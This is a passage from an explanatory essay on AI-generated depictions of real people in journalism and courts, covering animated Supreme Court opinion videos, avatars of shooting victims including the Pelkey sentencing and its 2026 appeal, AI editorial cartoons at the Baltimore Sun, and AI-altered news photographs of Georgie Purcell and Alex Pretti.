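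A weakness of the style is that viewers can see the picture is artificial but can't see that the voice is real. Someone who sees a cartoonish Roberts might reasonably assume that software made his voice too, and Goldman's previous project gives them some reason to. The Court started recording a year too late to capture *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in schools, so in 2024 Goldman's Brown Revisited used actors and AI to imitate the voices of the lawyers and Chief Justice Earl Warren. Breyer, by then retired, called it "amazing" but "a little creepy". Spooler and Idib worked on both projects, and a newcomer can learn which voices are authentic only from the accompanying explanations.

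A forger could also copy the style and add a cloned voice. On the Docket's best protection against this is its source audio, because anyone who doubts a clip can compare it with the archive recording. The recording is a stronger check than a transcript because it captures tone as well as words.

Brown reported that the animated look drew some negative comments on social media. Marotta reviewed the videos for Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for a more open Supreme Court. In *"On The Docket" Brings SCOTUS Opinion Announcements to Life Using AI*, he praised the authentic audio, the clear labels and the scholars' educational aims. But he found the justices "somewhat eerie, uncanny avatars" and compared watching them to playing a video game. He understood why the makers had done it and said it took a while to get used to.

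Marotta's main objection, which would apply however the figures looked, is that body language has meaning in a courtroom and audiences should see the real gestures. A more lifelike Roberts would still have invented gestures, and they would be harder to recognise as such. Marotta therefore prefers real cameras, and regards On the Docket as a "reasonable placeholder" until the Court admits them. He also argued that if its makers had not done it, somebody less principled would have. That is probably true, but somebody less principled could still do it.

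The figures may become more realistic. Johnson told Brown that the team was still debating this and that "everything is on the table". Some of the project's other goals favour more realism. In University of Minnesota's *On the Docket converts Supreme Court audio into AI-generated visuals*, Idib's founder said the design had one guiding question, how to make people feel they are sitting in the courtroom. Goldman tried Apple's Vision Pro headset in 2025 and now hopes to build an immersive, interactive Supreme Court. It would be hard to make visitors feel present in the room while also reminding them that it is artificial, and no outside rule requires the team to keep reminding them.

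### Short clips

On the Docket makes a full-length video of each majority opinion and dissent and cuts excerpts for social media. Goldman told Collins that the videos for two cases had drawn 100,000 views in two weeks. He doubted that young people would listen to 23 minutes of Sotomayor, but thought they would watch a minute at a time.

This is in tension with his complaint, in the same interview, that Irons had described, rather than included, a passage in which Chief Justice Warren Burger tried to be funny. Johnson also thinks the justices fear being excerpted. He has seen no sign that the live audio of arguments changed how the media quote them, but he says the justices believe the problem would be worse if people could see them as well as hear them. On the Docket's clips add video to the audio. Johnson says the aim is not to find clips that make a justice look good or bad. The full-length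 versions let viewers check an excerpt's context, though probably few will.

### No reply from the Court

Brown reported that the Supreme Court had not commented on the project by late February 2026. No justice has publicly responded to it since. Goldman told Collins that he had never had an official response to Oyez either, although the justices' clerks all know it.

The closest thing to an official view is the Judicial Conference's June 2026 letter to the Senate opposing courtroom cameras. ABA Journal's *Federal judiciary raises concerns over deepfakes when opposing courtroom cameras* quotes the Conference's secretary, Robert Conrad, who warned that deepfakes of federal proceedings could damage witnesses' reputations, help criminals commit fraud and add to the threats against judges. The letter was about cameras in the lower federal courts, not about On the Docket. Its argument is weaker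 for the Supreme Court because a witness such as Jane in the Combs trial may have no public recordings for a forger to copy, while the justices' voices are in the National Archives and their faces are in photographs and filmed speeches. Spooler made moving likenesses of them on the bench without any courtroom footage.

The Cameras in the Courtroom Act, one of the two bills that advanced that June, could make new re-creations unnecessary. It would require the Supreme Court to allow television coverage of its open sessions unless a majority of the justices decided that this would violate due process. The bill passed the committee by voice vote and now goes to the full Senate, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Judiciary Committee Advances Bipartisan Legislation to Shine Light on Federal Court Proceedings*. It would not provide footage of past sessions, however, which are the main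 focus of Goldman's plans. He estimates that there are about 300 hours of recorded announcements going back to the early 1990s, and would like to make videos of them all if he can find the money.

By the end of May 2026 the website listed three cases. The other two were the 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions and the 2025 decision that limited nationwide injunctions, which are court orders blocking a policy for everyone. Johnson also hopes to animate oral arguments, with the whole Court interacting. Justices interrupt one another and react to the lawyers' answers during arguments, so it would be much harder to avoid showing anyone irritated or in agreement.

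## AI avatars of the dead that say new words

On the Docket used words the justices really spoke, and Law&Crime kept to the transcript in its re-creations of the Combs trial. In 2025, two American families made AI avatars of relatives who had been shot dead, and the avatars spoke in the first person, using words the relatives had never said. Joaquin Oliver's parents offered his avatar to a journalist for an interview. Christopher Pelkey's sister played his avatar to the judge who was about to sentence his killer. In September 2026, an appeals court explained why the judge should not have relied on it.

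### Jim Acosta's interview with Joaquin Oliver's avatar

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him and 16 other people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, on 14 February 2018. His parents, Manuel and Patricia Oliver, founded the gun-control group Change the Ref. In 2024 they took part in The Shotline, a project that sent members of Congress recorded phone messages in AI copies of the voices of people killed with guns, including Joaquin's.

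Those messages were fixed recordings, but the avatar that Jim Acosta interviewed could answer questions. Acosta was CNN's chief White House correspondent during Trump's first term. He left the network in January 2025 and now publishes his own programme on the newsletter platform Substack. He released the interview on 4 August 2025, which would have been Joaquin's 25th birthday. Viewers saw an animated photograph of Joaquin that seemed to speak in a synthetic version of his voice.

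According to Manuel Oliver, the avatar drew on things his son had written, said and posted online, together with general information. In a typical system, a language model (software that composes text by predicting likely words) receives the question and background material about the person, then writes a reply. Other software turns the reply into speech, and nobody has to read it before the avatar speaks. If the background material does not cover a question, the model will usually answer anyway, in words people commonly use on the subject.

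Acosta asked the avatar what had happened to Joaquin, and it replied that gun violence at school had taken him from the world too soon. When Acosta asked for a solution, it recommended "stronger gun control laws, mental health support and community engagement", and talked about safe spaces and a culture of kindness. Many campaign groups could have given the same answer, and nothing in it depended on having known Joaquin, though he may well have agreed with all of it.

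Acosta then told Manuel Oliver that he "really felt like" he was speaking with Joaquin. Oliver said he understood that this was AI and that he could not bring his son back, but that hearing the voice was a blessing. He said his wife spent hours asking the avatar questions. He also hoped the avatar would gain followers online and take part in debates.

The reaction on social media was largely hostile. Many people called the interview ghoulish, and others pointed out that survivors of Parkland and other school shootings could have spoken for themselves. Acosta replied that the family had approached him. Manuel Oliver posted a video saying that he and his wife had the idea for the interview, and that people troubled by the AI "have the wrong problem", because the real problem was that somebody had shot his son.

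That is a good answer to anyone who thought Acosta had exploited a grieving family, but it does not address the point about survivors. A reporter can ask a survivor how she knows something, or whether she has changed her mind, and her answers are evidence of what she thinks. The avatar could have answered the same questions fluently, but its replies would have shown nothing about Joaquin's opinions beyond what was in the material his parents had supplied.

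### The video at the Pelkey sentencing

Gabriel Horcasitas shot Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, at a red light in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in November 2021. Pelkey, who was unarmed, had got out of his truck and was walking towards Horcasitas's vehicle. The first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but the verdicts did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter in 2025.

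Pelkey's older sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to write her victim impact statement, in which victims or their relatives tell the court how a crime has affected them. "I couldn't help hear his voice in my head," she said in OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025). She wrote a script for him, and her husband made the video, according to KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026). The family played it at the sentencing hearing on 1 May 2025, after nine relatives and friends had spoken.

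The avatar first said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. It thanked the people who had come, then told Horcasitas that the two of them probably could have been friends in another life and that it believed in forgiveness. The video also included real footage of Pelkey. Wales did not ask for any particular sentence in the script.

Chris Pelkey's family asked for the maximum sentence, but Judge Todd Lang said he had not heard Pelkey ask for it. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes Lang's remarks at length. He told the relatives that although they were angry, "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it". He also said that he loved the AI and that the forgiveness felt genuine.

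Lang plainly knew who had made the video, and he acknowledged with the words "as you saw it" that the forgiveness was the family's idea of what Pelkey felt. But he went on to talk about what he had heard Pelkey say.

He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter. This was the presumptive, or standard, term under Arizona law, and the longest available because the prosecution had alleged no aggravating factors. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), a blog post that quotes the appeal ruling extensively.

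It is hard to tell whether the video made Lang more lenient or harsher. A plea for forgiveness might shorten a sentence, but it could also lengthen one by making the dead man more likeable and his loss more painful. The total sentence does not make the effect clear either. Horcasitas also received more than two years for endangerment, because one of his shots had hit another vehicle. Lang let the two terms run at the same time, although the state had wanted them served consecutively. His trial lawyer, Jason Lamm, said in Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* that Horcasitas would therefore serve less time than the state had requested.

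Several legal scholars had few concerns about the video at the time. Maura Grossman, who studies the use of AI in litigation, saw no major legal or ethical problem because the audience was a judge and not a jury. Gary Marchant, a law professor, thought the video's value outweighed the prejudice in this case, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. Cynthia Godsoe, another law professor, called it a "disturbing trend" in an Associated Press report published by Newsday, and worried that it could lead to fake evidence that people fail to detect. Her concern doesn't fit this video well, since viewers were told in the video that it was AI. The appeals court later found a fault in it unrelated to detection.

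### State v. Horcasitas

Lamm filed a notice of appeal within days. He accepted that victims have an "unfettered right" to share their views at sentencing, as Michigan Public reported, but asked how much the judge had relied on the video. Kristen Reller, who took over for the appeal, argued that this reliance violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

An Associated Press report in The Akron Legal News sets out her objections. The video did not disclose who had written the words. Nothing in the record established that the words matched Pelkey's views, and Horcasitas had no meaningful chance to rebut them. The lifelike figure also gave the words an authenticity they would have lacked if a relative had read them aloud.

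The state and the family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, disputed this, arguing that the video was clearly credited as the sister's work and was no different from other videos shown at such hearings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state added that the words were reliable because they were what Wales believed her brother would have said, she had been close to him, and they agreed with a statement he had written himself, which his brother had read out in court. Prosecutors also argued that Lang had not taken the video into account when he set the sentence.

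Because Horcasitas's lawyer had not objected at the hearing, the appeals court looked only for fundamental error, meaning a mistake serious enough to deny the defendant a fair proceeding. On 30 September 2026 a three-judge panel unanimously found such an error. The judges upheld the conviction but vacated the manslaughter sentence and ordered a new sentencing. They wrote that no Arizona case had previously dealt with an AI depiction of a victim offered as an impact statement.

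The panel accepted the real footage of Pelkey in the family's video and did not object to emotional pictures as such. It compared the video with *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court decision about the murder of a police officer. The judge in that case had seen photographs of the officer's children at his grave, which the Supreme Court thought came close to the limit. Those photographs showed a real event, but the AI video "does not reflect actual events", the panel wrote, and showed a Pelkey "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". The video had therefore crossed the limit.

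The panel objected mainly that the video presented the family's beliefs as the victim's. When a relative says "my brother would have forgiven you", listeners know this is her opinion and can ask how well she knew him and whether she has reasons to remember him in a certain way. Nothing prompts them to ask those questions when the same thought comes from the brother's face and voice, as "I forgive". The panel wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what the victim thought.

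In the panel's view, the opening notice did not help either. Although the notice disclosed to the court that AI had made the picture and the voice, the figure also described the video as "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, in contrast to how the courtroom had portrayed him. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the panel wrote. A viewer could believe the notice and still think the forgiveness was Pelkey's own. In *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, the technology lawyer Evan Brown (2026) also reads the ruling as being about a problem of attribution that disclosure did not fix.

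The panel admitted that the record did not show precisely how the video had factored into the sentence, but, relying on Lang's own remarks, wrote that "there is no question it played a role". Wales thinks the remarks have misled people. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that Lang had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, and that the public was judging him by a soundbite, which she had posted on YouTube herself. As Bot Mutiny points out, Lang returns to the video several times in the remarks quoted in the opinion, so the panel had more than one sentence to go on.

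Wales also compared the video with early photography, which American courts took about 15 years to accept. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because judges had to learn to trust photographs as records of what had been in front of the camera, while the panel objected that this video recorded nothing, which better software would not change.

Gault reported that Lang himself would hold the new sentencing, which had no firm date in early October. A lawyer has warned the family that using AI again could lead to another appeal. Wales is prepared to read her brother's script in person. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will."

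### Whether the reasoning applies to an interview

The decision concerns criminal sentencing and does not bind journalists. Due process limits what the state may do to a defendant, so much of the opinion does not apply to Acosta's interview. The interview put nobody's liberty at stake, and anyone who disagreed with the avatar about gun laws could say so publicly the same day.

The reasoning about attribution also applies outside the courtroom. News audiences similarly rely on reporters to attribute to people only words those people said. An interview further implies that the person formed the answers himself, in response to the questions. Acosta's audience knew that Joaquin was dead and that the avatar was AI, as Lang knew about Pelkey. Acosta still came away feeling that he had spoken with Joaquin, and Lang still found Pelkey's forgiveness genuine. Two sympathetic men in emotional circumstances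 are thin evidence about audiences in general, but both already had all the information a label could have given them.

In one respect the interview was the weaker case. A person who had known Pelkey all his life wrote every sentence of his script, and a reporter can ask her why she chose each one. She kept the script separate from what the family wanted, which suggests that she was honestly trying to work out his view. If Joaquin's avatar worked in the usual way, his parents chose the material and the software composed the answer, so it is difficult to say whose opinion on mental health support the audience heard. Attributing it to his parents would be a guess, and there is even less basis for attributing it to Joaquin.

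Acosta presented the exchange as an interview on a news programme and asked the avatar for its policy views. Viewers expect the answers in an interview to be the interviewee's own, unlike the lines in a play, which they expect the author to have written. Defenders of the interview could say that viewers understood it as a memorial or a piece of campaigning theatre, and dramatists have long invented words for the dead without being accused of misquoting. That defence would be reasonable if the Olivers had published a monologue themselves.

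Acosta could have kept most of what mattered by putting the question about gun laws to Manuel Oliver, who was on the same programme. Oliver could have said what his son used to write and what he believes his son would want now, and viewers would have known that a bereaved father and campaigner was speaking. The avatar could then have appeared as something the family had made, with Oliver explaining what it meant to him. This would be consistent with the panel's reasoning. The panel faulted the video for passing off a relative's belief as the victim's statement, and relatives remain free to state their beliefs. A later section covers the separate question in defamation law of whether a caption can make up for a misleading picture.

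### What relatives can consent to

Acosta's first defence was that the parents had asked him. A stranger who animated a murdered teenager's photograph for an audience would be intruding on his family, but the parents' invitation almost entirely removes that objection. It also addresses some of the complaints about taste, since the people with most reason to be hurt by the avatar wanted it.

Parents' consent to the use of their dead son's face does not make the avatar's words an accurate account of his opinions. In the Arizona case, *State v. Horcasitas*, the family went beyond consent. They made the video, played it and defended it on appeal, where the Arizona Court of Appeals docket lists them separately from the state, with their own lawyer. The panel did not rule on consent, but it considered whether a loving sister's knowledge of her brother made the script reliable and decided that it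 did not.

Relatives also have their own aims. Wales told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge, which is what a victim impact statement is for. The Olivers want stricter gun laws. Neither aim is improper, but reporters normally disclose a source's interest in a subject, and an avatar hides that interest by speaking as the dead person. Joaquin's parents last knew him at 17, but the avatar gave opinions on what would have been his 25th birthday. Many people change their minds between those ages, and nobody can know whether he would have.

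Neither man could be asked. Wales told the Associated Press that she had considered the "ethics and morals" of scripting her brother, and she seems to have taken care over it. Jennifer Sellitti, a public defender, objected in the Law360 article to any guess at how a dead person would react, and suggested using words the person wrote while alive. The state cited a written statement by Pelkey as proof that the avatar's script was faithful, but the family could have used that statement to let the judge hear from him in his own words. An avatar reading it would still have had a made-up face and tone of voice.

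## AI portraits and cartoons of public figures

The Combs re-creations and the Pelkey avatar could mislead people because they looked and sounded like recordings of real people. A cartoon or stylised portrait is much less likely to mislead, since readers know it is somebody's comment on the person shown. News organisations have also used generative AI to make such pictures. Most of the anger that followed was on behalf of illustrators, and hardly any was on behalf of the people shown.

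### Alex Jones in an Atlantic newsletter

In early August 2022, a Texas jury ordered the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones to pay nearly $50 million to the parents of a child murdered in the Sandy Hook school massacre, which he had called a hoax. Days later, Charlie Warzel wrote about Jones in his newsletter for The Atlantic and illustrated the piece with an image he generated in Midjourney, which had opened to the public only weeks before. He prompted it to show Jones in an American office under fluorescent lights, and the credit line named the software.

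Illustrators complained on social media that a magazine with The Atlantic's money and reputation could afford to pay an artist. Warzel replied in a second newsletter, *I Went Viral in the Bad Way*, that he would otherwise have used an agency photograph, so he had not thought he was taking a commission from anyone. But he accepted that a well-known magazine's example mattered, and that there were unsettled questions about how the tools used artists' work and how they would affect artists' incomes. He stopped using the tools for the newsletter.

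The clear AI credit did not calm the critics, who were not complaining of being deceived. If anything, it provoked them, because they learned from it that nobody had hired an illustrator.

### The New Yorker's portrait of Sam Altman

The New Yorker published a profile of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in April 2026. Its illustration shows him in a blue sweater with a blank expression. Detached faces hover around his head, some angry and some wailing, and he holds another in his hands. The credit reads "Visual by David Szauder; Generated using A.I."

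Szauder has worked with collage, video and computer-generated art for more than a decade. He described his process to Cath Virginia, an art director at The Verge, who reviewed the picture in *Your article about AI doesn’t need AI art*. He believes an image must form "in the human mind, not in the machine" before anything else happens, and he began with a clear idea of where he wanted the figure and its heads. He then shaped the faces with Photoshop and AI-based editing, corrected flawed results by hand, and tried out different clothes and lighting. He did not say which AI tools he had used.

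Aviva Michaelov, The New Yorker's digital design director, said that Szauder had sent about 15 sketches, one of which led to the final picture, to the senior art director, Supriya Kalidas. In that respect the picture was an ordinary commission, in which an editor considered an artist's proposals and the magazine credited the artist. The New Yorker had commissioned an AI animation from him before.

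Virginia objected mainly to the picture and not much to the hiring, although she thought the hiring could help make AI normal in illustration. The picture more or less conveyed the profile's point, which she took to be that nobody can trust Altman, but it relied on the creepiness of AI animation and added nothing new about AI or its industry. Readers who did not recognise the signs of AI could miss the commentary. She also noticed that some of the faces barely look like Altman, a fault she thought a portrait illustrator could have avoided.

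The poor likeness also matters for fairness to Altman. Anger on a recognisable face is a comment on him, but a face that doesn't resemble him may be only a software error, and viewers can't easily tell whether the artist intended it. Because Szauder had signed the work, The Verge could ask him about it. He said that the software's results were often "imperfect or flawed", and that he and the magazine had spent considerable time refining the expressions. So the anger and the wailing were deliberate, though some of the mismatched features may not have been.

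### The Baltimore Sun's cartoons

In the summer of 2026, the Baltimore Sun began publishing AI images where readers would expect a political cartoon. The Daily Cartoonist, a trade news site, reported the practice on 4 September in *Baltimore Sun Going With A.I. Cartoons* (2026). Ten days later, its *More About Baltimore Sun’s A.I. (Anti-Integrity) Cartoons* (2026) traced what was apparently the first example to 14 August and listed at least six more up to 11 September. The practice has continued since, and the site's *AI Discusses Baltimore Sun’s AI Cartoons* (2026) reproduces an image from 9 November.

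Baltimore's mayor, Brandon Scott, appears repeatedly. The picture of 4 September showed him with residents of Fells Point, a waterfront neighbourhood. Shen and Reutter (2026), in *A.I. “slops” over into political cartooning at The Baltimore Sun*, thought everyone in it, including the mayor, looked generic. The next day's picture showed aides rubbing their chins as they listened anxiously to him. Judging by their links, other cartoons concern the city councilman Mark Conway, Senator Chris Van Hollen and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore.

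The caption on the Fells Point picture read "Produced using artificial intelligence tools by The Baltimore Sun editorial staff". Popverse's *The Baltimore Sun’s AI cartoons have drawn a blistering response* (2026) noted that the paper does not disclose which staff members were involved. The caption doesn't name the tools either. Readers therefore know that the picture was made with AI but not who decided what it should show.

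The practice caused particular anger because the paper used to employ Kevin Kallaugher, who signs his work KAL. He drew for the Sun for about three decades and was twice a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. The paper dropped him in the summer of 2025, telling him it was cutting costs, according to Shen (2025), in *Baltimore Sun fires its longtime cartoonist, Kevin “KAL” Kallaugher*. He was fairly sure the real reason was his politics. David Smith, the conservative chairman of the broadcaster Sinclair, had bought the Sun in January 2024, and Kallaugher's cartoons regularly mocked Trump. When the AI pictures appeared, Kallaugher wrote that the paper had let him go "only to replace me with AI slop".

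Trif Alatzas, the Sun's publisher and editor-in-chief, did not answer Shen and Reutter's questions about the cartoons. The closest he has come to defending them is an earlier statement about AI-written text. After the Sun ran two stories in February 2026 that an AI tool had written and staff had reviewed, he said the paper would look for responsible uses of the technology and be transparent about them. He also said that there might be some mistakes, and that ignoring "this powerful tool would be a mistake" (Baltimore Brew, *Union denounces AI-generated news stories*, 2026). He had not told his political reporters about the AI stories on their beat. Dan Belson, the acting head of the staff union, learned of them from a former colleague.

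By the standard Alatzas set in February, the cartoon caption discloses enough about the software but not about the people involved. His statement also does not explain why an opinion page needs AI pictures. A newspaper can argue that AI helps reporters get through documents or data faster, but a cartoon is meant to express somebody's view.

### Paid work

The Association of American Editorial Cartoonists and the Herb Block Foundation, named after a Washington Post cartoonist, both wrote open letters to the Baltimore Sun. Murphy (2026), in *An Open Letter to the Publisher and Editors of the Baltimore Sun*, condemned AI on behalf of the association for "its theft from artists", its use of the planet's resources and its threat to original thought, and also attacked cost-cutting. Rogers (2026), in *Open Letter on AI use in editorial cartooning*, called the Sun's pictures a textbook example of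 the threat to human jobs, then criticized AI companies that take artists' work without permission. Critics often combine the complaints about jobs and theft, but a publisher could address one without addressing the other.

Whether an AI picture takes work from someone depends on what the publisher would have used instead. Warzel would have used an agency photograph. The New Yorker paid an artist to work with an art director, much as it would have for a painted portrait. Neither case is a clear loss of work, although a magazine that gets used to AI pictures may later decide it needs fewer artists.

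The Daily Cartoonist's *KAL Interviewed About The Artificial Baltimore Sun* (2026) insists that Kallaugher's firing had nothing to do with AI, because a year separated it from the Sun's use of AI images. The site complains that the editors could have hired one of the many conservative cartoonists to illustrate their ideas. The Sun still prints hand-drawn cartoons from a syndicate, which sells the same drawing to many newspapers. Syndicated cartoonists have little reason to draw Baltimore's mayor or a dispute on its council, because few other papers would buy the result. A local paper used to need a local cartoonist for that, but the Sun now produces such pictures with AI. AI did not cause Kallaugher's dismissal, but it has made it easier for the paper not to replace him.

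Cartoonists worry about the precedent as much as about the one job. Clay Jones, a cartoonist on the association's board, told Varela (2026), in *Saying No to AI Slop — and The Baltimore Sun*, that a newspaper with the Sun's history lends the practice legitimacy, and that others may decide they can ignore their own ethics policies. He had asked one of his clients, which uses AI in its advertising, what its policy was, and hadn't got much of an answer. Kallaugher believes this is the first time AI cartoons have become a regular feature of an American publication. Both men have an obvious stake in the outcome, but they also know the market. Virginia, a former freelance artist, says publications in trouble often cut their art budgets first. She also says there are no statistics for editorial illustrators, so the scale of the loss is known only from anecdotes.

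Some illustrators use the tools themselves, including a few who feed their own work into image generators to keep earning a living. Joe Dworetzky used ChatGPT to make a cartoon of Altman and Elon Musk, which The Daily Cartoonist reproduced from Bay City News. Artists who use AI can still be paid, as Szauder was, so the labour objection is to publishers who use it to avoid hiring anyone.

### Training on artists' work

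Paying an illustrator does not resolve the complaint about training data. Rogers objects that AI companies train image generators on artists' work taken from the internet "without permission, credit, or compensation" and make billions from it. In a column quoted by The Daily Cartoonist, the cartoonist Ted Rall raised the idea of a class action against OpenAI and the users of its software. He argues that the model Sun staff prompted, whether ChatGPT or another, drew on stolen material to produce the cartoon. The Sun has not confirmed that it used ChatGPT. Whether unlicensed training is legally theft is a separate question from whether it is fair to the artists.

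If Rall is right about the method, the software may have learned partly from Kallaugher's own drawings, which the Sun published for decades. Nobody could confirm this by looking at the mayor's AI face, because a model trained on millions of images does not normally paste in pieces of a single image that an artist could identify as his own.

Direct copying is easier to prove because anyone can compare the two drawings. In The Daily Cartoonist's *Ohman Informs the Public re*, the cartoonist Jack Ohman described how an account called ToonAmerica ran drawings by Pedro Molina and Rick McKee through AI and posted the nearly identical results on Facebook with its own signature. Molina and McKee have grounds for complaint against the account's owner, whatever one thinks about how the software was trained.

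Szauder has tried to deal with the training problem. According to a 2025 profile in Whitehot Magazine, which Virginia cites, he wrote his own software to generate pictures from archive material and uses what he calls "ethically clarified source materials". That would be a good answer for a picture made entirely this way, but he has not said whether the Altman portrait was, and the credit line "Generated using A.I." would fit either case. Warzel could not give this answer because he had used a commercial generator whose training he did not control, which was one reason he gave for stopping.

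The training objection concerns the people whose work was used to train the software, and it would apply equally to an AI picture of a bowl of fruit. It is no reason to think that Jones, Altman or Scott was wronged.

### Fairness to the person shown

Neither open letter to the Sun complained on Mayor Scott's behalf. Cartoonists are badly placed to make that complaint, because their own work is unfair by design. A satire researcher who had interviewed Kallaugher describes satire as part reality and part fiction, and says that it thrives on "simplification and exaggeration" (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). A caricature enlarges a few features of a face, usually to make a point about character. American law gives such exaggeration wide protection, and some labelling laws treat satire more lightly, as later sections explain.

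Kallaugher described how he draws public figures in Harvard Magazine's *Truer than Reality* (2022). He can stretch foreheads, hair, eyebrows, chins, noses and ears the most. He found the presidential candidate Ross Perot boring to draw because his big ears and square head already made him look like a cartoon. He preferred Senator John McCain, whose stony face could suddenly break into a cherub's smile. Kallaugher first reads the news, talks to editors and friends, decides how he feels about the subject, and considers whether a cartoon is the right way to express that. He then makes rough thumbnail sketches and shows a version to his editors before starting the slow work in ink.

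Kallaugher makes mistakes too. Early in his career, The Economist asked him for a caricature of Henry Rosovsky, a Harvard dean, but had no photograph to give him. He drew Rosovsky from memory, with a big forehead, very thick glasses and a mole beneath the lip. When he began to introduce himself to Rosovsky at a reunion some 35 years later, Rosovsky told him the mole was on the other side.

Scott could complain to the Sun about a picture of himself, but he would not know whom to ask for an explanation, and the person who wrote the prompt might not have one. Varela mocked the "deer-in-the-headlights gazes" in the picture of the mayor's meeting. In a drawing, that stare would express the artist's opinion that Scott's circle was panicking. In an AI picture, neither Scott nor other readers can tell whether somebody asked for frightened faces or the software produced a common defect that nobody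 at the paper bothered to correct.

Software can supply the argument of a cartoon as well as the faces. The opinion editors of a Colorado newspaper, The Durango Herald, asked ChatGPT for a graphic about possible weekend parking charges. Ballantine, in *Editorial cartoon*, told readers that the software "selected the raccoon and the cookie jar". When the editors asked it to change the wording on the cap from "City of" to "Transit", it replaced the image with a man putting cookies into a jar. A raccoon at a cookie jar suggests that the city is a thief, while a man filling the jar suggests almost the opposite. Neither picture showed a public figure, but a similar unrequested change could make a mayor look like a thief or a benefactor. Ballantine explained to his readers what had happened, but the Sun's caption has no such explanation.

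The Sun could reply that it takes responsibility for the picture, as newspapers always have for unsigned editorials. That reasonably answers the charge that nobody is accountable, because a paper that prints a picture adopts it, whoever or whatever made it. But the writers of an unsigned editorial chose its words and can defend them to the mayor's office. Editors who accept a generated picture can be blamed for it without being able to say why the mayor looks as he does. In a passage that Virginia quotes, the US Copyright Office says that however often a user revises a prompt, the result reflects "acceptance of the AI system's interpretation" and not authorship. The office was deciding who can own a picture, but its description also fits an editor who accepts one.

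A named cartoonist also has views that an owner may not share. The Daily Cartoonist says that the Sun fired Kallaugher because he would not ease up on Trump, and that the AI cartoons promote the owner's opinions. The paper gave a different reason for the firing, and newspapers have long picked cartoonists partly for their politics. Even a cartoonist chosen for his politics can refuse an idea or tell the editor that it is unfair, while an image generator will normally draw whatever its maker permits.

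AI cartoons of public figures also depend on what the software's maker allows. Until March 2025, ChatGPT's users could not easily generate pictures of public figures. OpenAI then loosened the rules and said that this would allow more "satire and political commentary", according to the article that The Daily Cartoonist reproduced. The change let Dworetzky make his cartoon of Altman with a product of Altman's own company. OpenAI could tighten the rules again, and newspapers that relied on its software for cartoons would then be limited in whom they could mock.

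Rogers also complained in his letter that the Fells Point picture was not satire at all, but "nothing more than an ad" for the neighbourhood's businesses. He quoted Herb Block's view that cartooning is suited to "scoffing at the high and the mighty". A cheerful street scene with the mayor in it does not meet that standard, whoever drew it. The Sun's picture of the anxious aides seems closer to satire, since it makes fun of people in power. Whether the paper intended the expressions also matters most in that picture.

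## Altered and fabricated photographs published as real

Readers take a news photograph, unlike a cartoon, as a record of what was in front of the camera, so an AI picture that passes for a photograph can change what they believe happened. Since 2024, newsrooms have published several such pictures, mostly by mistake. Some were real photographs altered with AI, and others showed scenes that never took place.

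### Georgie Purcell's dress

On 29 January 2024 the Melbourne bulletin of the Australian broadcaster Nine News ran a story about duck hunting with an altered photograph of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian parliament for the Animal Justice Party. The altered version showed her in a white crop top and skirt, with her midriff bare and her breasts enlarged. Purcell posted the original, in which she wore a white dress, and wrote that she couldn't imagine this happening to a male MP.

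Mediaweek's *9News boss apologises to Victorian MP Georgie Purcell after airing gaffe* reported that Hugh Nailon, who ran the Melbourne newsroom, apologised the next day. He said his graphics department had resized an image from the internet to fit the programme's format, and "automation by Photoshop" had changed it. The New Daily's *Adobe casts doubt on Nine's photo-editing excuse* (2024) reports that the network denied any staff member was behind the alteration. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, responded that the changes would have needed "human intervention and approval", according to Women's Agenda's *Adobe confirms edited image of Georgie Purcell would have required 'human intervention'*.

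Both accounts could be largely true. *Nine was slammed for 'AI editing' a Victorian MP's dress* (Thomson, 2024) points out that generative tools had arrived in Photoshop over the previous months. One extends a picture past its original edge by generating what might lie there. If the photograph from the internet stopped near Purcell's waist, software filling a taller frame had to make up the rest of her outfit, and could have produced a bare stomach and a skirt without anybody asking for them. Somebody would still have had to choose the tool and accept the result. Both companies also had a reason to put the blame elsewhere. Purcell accepted the apology and told Melbourne radio that Nine had treated her with "compassion".

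### The portrait of Alex Pretti

Nine's graphics department altered its picture. Two years later the American cable channel MS NOW, known as MSNBC until late 2025, broadcast a picture that someone outside the channel had altered.

On 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis. Two days later, Nicolle Wallace, host of MS NOW's *Deadline: White House*, reported on the killing while the screen showed a picture of Pretti in scrubs. Fox News quoted her as saying that the Trump administration was "demanding once again that you not believe your eyes and ears". Viewers soon noticed that the face on the screen did not match a similar picture released by Pretti's union.

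The original was Pretti's staff portrait from the Department of Veterans Affairs. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026), the available copy looked poor because it was a photograph of a photograph, and somebody, probably an internet user, ran it through a generative AI model to make it clearer. The result had broader shoulders, more tanned skin and a less prominent nose. The fact-checking site Snopes compared the two images and found that the real Pretti had less hair and a thinner face and neck. The AI had also turned the embroidered lettering on his shirt into gibberish, which was visible when the picture was enlarged.

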